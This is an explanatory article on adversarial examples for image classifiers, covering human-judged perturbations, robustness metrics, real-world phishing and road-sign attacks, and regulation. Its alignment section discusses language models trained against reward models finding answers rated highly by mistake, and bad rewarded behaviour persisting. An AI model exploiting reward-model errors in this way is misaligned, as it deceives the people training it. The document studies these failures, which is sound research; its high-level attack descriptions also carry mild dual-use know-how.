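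To find such images on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits and looked for the closest training digit of another class to each, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved each test digit towards its match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within the budget. Forty people labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

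One of the tested defences came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their original, correct label under any change up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated images, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with the human judges on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and changes within this limit often make the original label wrong.

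More robust networks were generally worse at matching human judgement. On the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers at a perturbation budget of 0.4, an undefended network gave people's new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% robust accuracy at the same budget, did so 8% of the time. Even adversarial training at budgets below 0.1 made networks more likely than the undefended one to miss such changes in label.

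Training can produce such a classifier because the dataset contains few of the in-between digits that would reveal its errors. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude cues work unusually well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations, but it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack reduced the problem, though networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

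MNIST budgets are much larger than those for photographs, so the size of the effect may not carry over. However, some ImageNet photographs are vulnerable at moderate budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) tried to exclude changes of this kind from an attack at 16/255, and the robust accuracy of every RobustBench classifier in its comparison rose. Part of the rise may be due to a weaker attack, since the test ran AutoAttack first and then adjusted the changes to fit the tighter limit.

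### Images chosen to divide robust classifiers

Adversarial training constrains a network only close to its training images. Further away, two equally robust classifiers can have very different decision boundaries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) searched for images that reveal these differences between four ImageNet classifiers. All four were adversarially trained at 4/255 and had robust accuracies of 42% to 62% under AutoAttack.

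1. They chose two classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. They fed 22 candidate inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates images. Each input held 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that set the mixture of the target classes.
3. They scored each image x by −log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x), which is low only when both classifiers are confident in their own targets.
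4. They moved the search towards the better candidates and repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

The score is 0.92 when the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.21 when both are 0.9. The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. Using BigGAN also keeps the images object-like, whereas earlier searches that changed pixels directly often produced images that nobody could recognise.

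Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of targets, and four classifiers give six pairs of classifiers. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most divisive images for each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty participants then judged 168 images each, choosing between the two target classes and stating how sure they were. Ten participants judged each image.

| Prediction of a participant's choice | Agreement |
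|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images optimised against it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images optimised against others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another single participant, on all images | 81.3% on average |

Agreement in the first row is at chance, and confusing pictures don't explain this. The classifiers agreed with participants only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time where all ten gave the same answer, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time where participants said they were certain. A measure that also took confidence into account showed a weak correspondence between the two convolutional networks and people.

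However, the four figures in that row had to average about 50%. The two classifiers always chose different labels and participants had to pick one of those labels, so every answer matched exactly one classifier. One classifier could still have matched most of the answers. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came close to this with real people, so people reject many of each classifier's confident labels.

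A random sample of photographs would have missed most of these errors. Suppose two classifiers each differ from human judgement on 2% of photographs, and never on the same ones. In 1,000 random photographs, they would disagree with each other on about 40, and each would agree with people 98% of the time. In 1,000 images selected because the classifiers disagree, their average agreement with people would be 50%. The selected images show that the errors exist, but can't be used to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

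The 17 further classifiers give a milder test, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them in the search. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. This agreement didn't correlate significantly with clean accuracy or with accuracy under PGD, so more robust classifiers didn't reliably agree more with people. But 17 classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The study also included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these classifiers closer to human judgement.

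### Evidence of partial alignment

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared classifiers with human judgement in 2020, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to Reznik and colleagues, when an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagreed about an image, people's judgements tended to match those of the adversarially trained network.

The gradients of robust networks also suggest that these networks respond to some of the features that people use. Tsipras and colleagues used a robust CIFAR-10 network to compute perturbations, within a budget of 32/255, that gradually made images of one class look like another to people. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network usually look like noise. Meaningful gradients don't prove that a network is robust, though, as the multi-scale defence showed.

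Reznik and colleagues cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) as finding that images optimised on robust networks also shift human behavioural responses, and Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) as finding similar effects on responses in monkey visual cortex. They also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural responses than ordinary ones did.

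These results are compatible with the poor agreement on divisive images. A change to an image can push a network and people towards the same label, which is evidence of alignment, even if they place the boundary between the labels differently. For example, in a series of pictures that changes gradually from a cat to a dog, a network might switch its label a third of the way along and people two thirds of the way. The same change pushes both towards "dog", but they disagree about every picture in the middle third.

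### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare the set of images that a network assigns to a class with the much smaller set that people would assign to it. They call the network's set its perceptual manifold and define it as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to raise the probability until it passes 0.9.

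They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the sampled images along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the images vary equally in two directions. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give only about 1.2. The other estimate, 2NN, divides the distance from each sample to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds t is t⁻ᵈ. The ratio should therefore exceed 1.1 for 83% of samples in two dimensions but only 15% in twenty. With too few samples, 2NN underestimates the dimension.

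| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images found for an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images found for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, hence the name. Both estimates fell as robust accuracy rose across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio showed the same trend on ImageNet, where the ordinary ResNet-50 scored above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

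Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space lies close to every image. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, those missing dimensions contribute about 510 when d = 10 and only 2 when d = 3,060. (A second term depends on the size of the ellipsoid.)

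The correlation is striking, but it is weaker evidence that high dimension causes fragility than it looks, because fragility could instead produce the high estimates. If a network's probability for "cat" varies continuously and exceeds 0.9 at one image, it also exceeds 0.9 at all images close enough to it. Strictly speaking, the set of images above 0.9 then has the full 3,072 dimensions for every such network. The two estimates measure the spread of the images that the search returns. For a fragile network, the search stops after a tiny change and returns an image very like the original noise, which varies in every direction, so the estimated dimension could be high for that reason alone.

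Differences in confidence also complicate the comparison. When ordinary networks classify a test image correctly, they often give the chosen label a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks give it 0.6 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 that is unremarkable for an ordinary network is therefore extreme for a robust one. Rescaling a network's scores would also change which images pass the threshold.

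For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some of the sampled images for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, all the images shown looked like noise. Robust training can thus make the images a network assigns to a class look more like that class to humans, though so far only for some classes.

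### The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score

A classifier can also fail on changes that leave the object obvious to everyone but that its developer never trained against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, propose a score for this, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). For an attack A, it compares the classifier's accuracy at six perturbation sizes with the best that adversarial training against A itself achieved:

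$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

Elastic, one of the attacks, warps the image by moving its pixels slightly. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its adversarial training accuracy (ATA) values at six attack sizes are 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3. A classifier with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 2% has a total of 242, about 60% of 402.3, so its UAR is 60. A UAR of 100 means doing as well as a classifier trained on the attack, which may still be a low accuracy at the largest sizes.

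Kang and colleagues average the UAR over six attacks other than the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 ones: Elastic, ℓ1, a perturbation of the image's compressed JPEG form, and computed patterns of fog, snow and striped noise.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | Mean UAR, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
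| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 (pixel values from 0 to 255) | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some adversarial training helps against attacks it didn't include. Beyond 8/255, however, the ℓ∞ score keeps rising for a while as the mean score against unseen attacks falls, so a developer who watched only the ℓ∞ score would choose a worse network for general use. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the same work, gives the example of ℓ1 attacks, against which increasing ℓ∞ training first helps and then hurts. Training on ℓ2 generalised better than training on ℓ∞. Combining the two took twice the computation and raised the best mean only from 50.7 to 50.9.

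An expanded version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), keeps the title but replaces the score with Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2). UA2 is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy under eight attacks, each at a medium strength that the team checked with human viewers. The newest network in the comparison, DINOv2, dates from 2023 and was trained on a large collection of unlabelled images.

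| ImageNet classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
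| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's UA2 several times over. But the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large, with no measurable ℓ∞ robustness, did better than either robust ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has at least partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks, but not ℓ∞ robustness. UA2 may therefore follow general capability more closely than ℓ∞ robustness does, which would make it a less distinct measure of safety.

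The average also hides large differences between attacks. Under the Snow attack, the robust ConvNeXt-base kept 30.2% accuracy and the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large kept 4.0%. Under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons, the robust model kept 2.5% and the ordinary one 16.1%. *Position*, a 2024 paper on resilience against adversarial examples, points out that researchers still know little about which other attacks a given defence will withstand.

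### Blur, fog and other common corruptions

Because real fog doesn't adapt to a classifier, tests of common corruptions apply blur, noise, fog or snow at random and measure the accuracy that remains. They estimate average performance under such conditions, while attacks are used to search for the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their attacks lowered accuracy moderately before optimisation, about as much as common corruptions do, and greatly after it. Kang and colleagues noticed that the optimised snow was often lighter than the random snow but still lowered accuracy more.

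A high score under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks is an unreliable predictor of robustness to fog. In tests by Kang and colleagues, ℓ2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except Fog. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations and uses no attack, raised a ResNet-50's UAR against Fog from 15.8 to 28.6 and against Snow from 11.9 to 24.7. The network's clean accuracy also rose, from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its UAR against Fog from 14.1 to 26.2.

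Neither method gave much protection against ordinary adversarial perturbations. The ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had an ℓ∞ UAR of 6.1, and the network trained on a billion images had 3.0. A developer who expects bad weather and no attacker could reasonably prefer AugMix to adversarial training, but would need to test the classifier on images of that weather, because these Fog and Snow scores come from computed worst cases.

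## Robustness scores and the safety of deployed classifiers

A deployed classifier can be safe in two senses. It can be secure, meaning it resists people who try to make it fail, or reliable, meaning it works dependably when nobody is trying to break it. A small-norm robustness score, such as robust accuracy at 8/255, measures only part of each.

For security, a robustness score measures resistance to an attacker who knows the weights and can change every pixel, but only slightly. For reliability, it gives a worst case. Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if an adversary can't cause an error on purpose, chance won't cause it either. This is right within the perturbation budget. If no change of up to 8/255 alters the label a classifier gives an image, camera noise of that size can't either. But fog and blur can change pixels by far more than 8/255, so the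 guarantee doesn't cover them. A low score is also weak evidence of unreliability, because random noise does far less damage than a computed change of the same size.

### Who needs an imperceptible change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) grouped attackers by which inputs they are free to submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

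| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything | a face image or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |
| Anything with certain content | a spam picture that still delivers its advertisement |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| A given image, as long as its content survives | a pirated boxing match, cropped to escape a copyright filter |
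| A given image, with no visible change | none found |

Most papers on defences assumed something close to the last row. Their usual example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against any classifier. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down in the wind.

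Gilmer and colleagues also tested a small-norm defence, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, against an attacker who ignores the norm. At the time, nobody had broken the network within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could change background pixels by any amount, although the digits stayed clearly readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts.

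The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it raises the classifier's error rate on unmodified images.

In the paper, Ian Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagrees with the others about this attack. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other classifiers. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors near almost any image. A mistake on a random photograph is much less useful to an attacker who needs the classifier to get one particular photograph wrong.

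### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also studied a commercial deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training set, and when the researchers examined some of the others, they found tricks that have been known for decades.

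Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages. According to a summary in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of threats, the most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 cases), blurring its logo (23) and cropping the logo (20). Other components of the detection system still caught pages that the image model missed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that simply removing the logo defeats detectors that need it to identify the brand.

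However, the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any phishing page the detector confidently labelled harmless. Computed attacks often cause such confident errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their maxout network. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one has been able to prove it.

Simple tricks also take attackers less effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries doesn't show how long an attack takes.

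Attackers also have to get past the whole system around a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers. The first layers block bulk attacks such as repeated queries, and few events reach the last, where deep learning is most useful. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) likewise object in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. Robust accuracy measured on the network alone can therefore greatly understate how well the system resists the same attacker.

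#### When a robust model is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) advise most companies against building robust models. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are successful attacks. Even if attacks had no effect on the robust model, it would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be the better choice, before counting the extra cost of training. They prefer measures such as limiting who can query the model, retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its predictions.

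This example and the earlier threshold of 1.5% attacked images for the top RobustBench classifier both assume that a successful attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much damage, the threshold falls to about 0.015%, or one image in 6,700. A robust model could therefore be worthwhile for fraud detection or border control even if attacks are rare, provided the attackers use small perturbations.

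Raff and colleagues accept that unequal costs can justify a robust model. They reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, drawn mainly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and concluded that robust training helps most when a data breach has already given attackers inside knowledge, or when a company ships its model to customers who can reverse-engineer it.

### Small perturbations as a minimal test

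Small-norm robustness may be worth measuring even if no attacker ever exploits the lack of it. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem. It is easy to score because a slightly altered image should keep its label, and they hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. On this view, a trustworthy classifier should at least give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed.

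Carlini makes a similar case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" after an invisible change. He says this isn't a real threat, but thinks it reveals something fundamental about how machine learning models fail. Carlini (2021) writes that he doesn't care whether a defence is robust, only whether researchers learn something new from it.

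The hoped-for general solution hasn't appeared. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the best defences trained directly on the small-norm problem and did not seem to work against other threats. Kang and colleagues later reported somewhat better results, finding that moderate ℓ∞ training also helped against attacks not used in training.

Failing the minimal test is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that the classifier reacts strongly to patterns that people ignore, while a pass rules out only this defect. The test is fair only when the perturbation budget is too small to change the correct label, and on CIFAR-10 even 8/255 is sometimes too large.

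### Altered road signs

The best-known physical tests used road signs. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A research classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible, so the experiment tested a different threat from the faint perturbations used for most robustness scores. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

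Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars more generally. They drove four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models, towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with stickers meant to prevent the cars from detecting the signs.

The team computed three published attacks against each of two publicly available detectors, because the cars' own software is secret. This gave six versions of each altered sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The team tested each of the 30 combinations in three drives.

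The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked on all three runs, and both of these combinations involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacks were not computed for.

#### Why the laboratory results carried over poorly

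One likely reason is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues put a sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An attack meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach.

Suppose a car has six independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects. An attack that defeats each detection with a probability of 90% hides the sign on only 53% of approaches. Memory makes attacks that create a false sign more likely to succeed, because one false detection is enough. If such an attack has a 10% chance of working each time, it succeeds on 47% of approaches.

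Averaging an attack's success rate over distance hides how much the rate varies. In tests with full access to a research detector, one hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% between 0 and 30 metres, but only 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the attack's estimated success rate fell to 6.6%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six altered stop signs, and the car that failed twice did remember signs. The attacks probably also transferred poorly to the cars' unknown detectors. An attacker who obtained a car's software might do much better, and Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for that situation. Wang, Xie and colleagues say there is no generally effective way to reverse-engineer these systems yet.

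The tests took place at 5 mph in bright sunshine, and three runs is a small sample. An attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. The researchers also had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public, although their versions performed about as well as the originals or better in the original settings. The results are good evidence that these attacks don't work reliably across commercial cars, but they don't show that every car is safe from such attacks.

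### A small model of the alignment problem

Some AI safety researchers study adversarial images as a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. People can recognise a cat but can't write down the rule they use, so they convey it to a classifier through labelled examples. The classifier agrees with them on nearly all ordinary images, but an attacker can make a small change to almost any of those images that causes the classifier to mislabel it. Developers also use examples to convey values and preferences, and ordinary tests may miss the failures there too. The argument is that if researchers can't solve the problem for small pictures with known labels, they are unlikely to solve the harder one.

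A more specific argument concerns reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model's predictions. This training resembles an adversarial attack because it searches for answers that the reward model rates highly, including ones it rates highly by mistake.

Critics reply that developers can limit this search by penalising answers that stray too far from those of the original language model, and by collecting fresh human judgements to correct the reward model during training. The reward model then needs to be accurate only on the answers that the current language model gives, and poor robustness mainly means that developers need more human judgements. Defenders of the analogy doubt that people could supply enough judgements, especially when a model has to learn skills beyond those in its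 original training data. They also worry that once training has rewarded a bad behaviour, further training may not fully remove it.

Adversarial training offers some evidence on this dispute because it also corrects a network's mistakes as an attack finds them. The best result on CIFAR-10 took hundreds of millions of generated images and is still far from complete robustness, so correcting errors one by one can require a great deal of data. But the image results may exaggerate the difficulty, because training a language model with a penalty for straying from its original behavior is a weaker search for errors than AutoAttack.

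Carlini thinks the analogy holds as a warning, but that alignment will be harder to test. An image classifier has a clear goal, to keep the right label, and an attacker can follow gradients to check whether it does. No formula determines whether an answer helps someone build a bomb, and an attacker can't adjust words as smoothly as pixel values. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he says he can judge an image defence in two days, but that nobody knows how to do this for a language model. He grants that text might be easier to defend because it offers fewer possible changes. He advises alignment researchers to look for approaches that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first.

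### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It separates the two senses of safety by placing resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but specifies no norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

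These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to road-sign recognition in cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate approval rules.

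The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and places adversarial examples under "evasion". The taxonomy is voluntary guidance on terms and defences, and sets no passing score.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals more directly with neural network robustness. Part 1, from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness, and Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include proofs based on interval bounds. Neither part sets a numerical threshold, so a developer who offers robust accuracy as evidence of safety under any of these documents has to justify the norm, the budget and the required score from the risks of the system.
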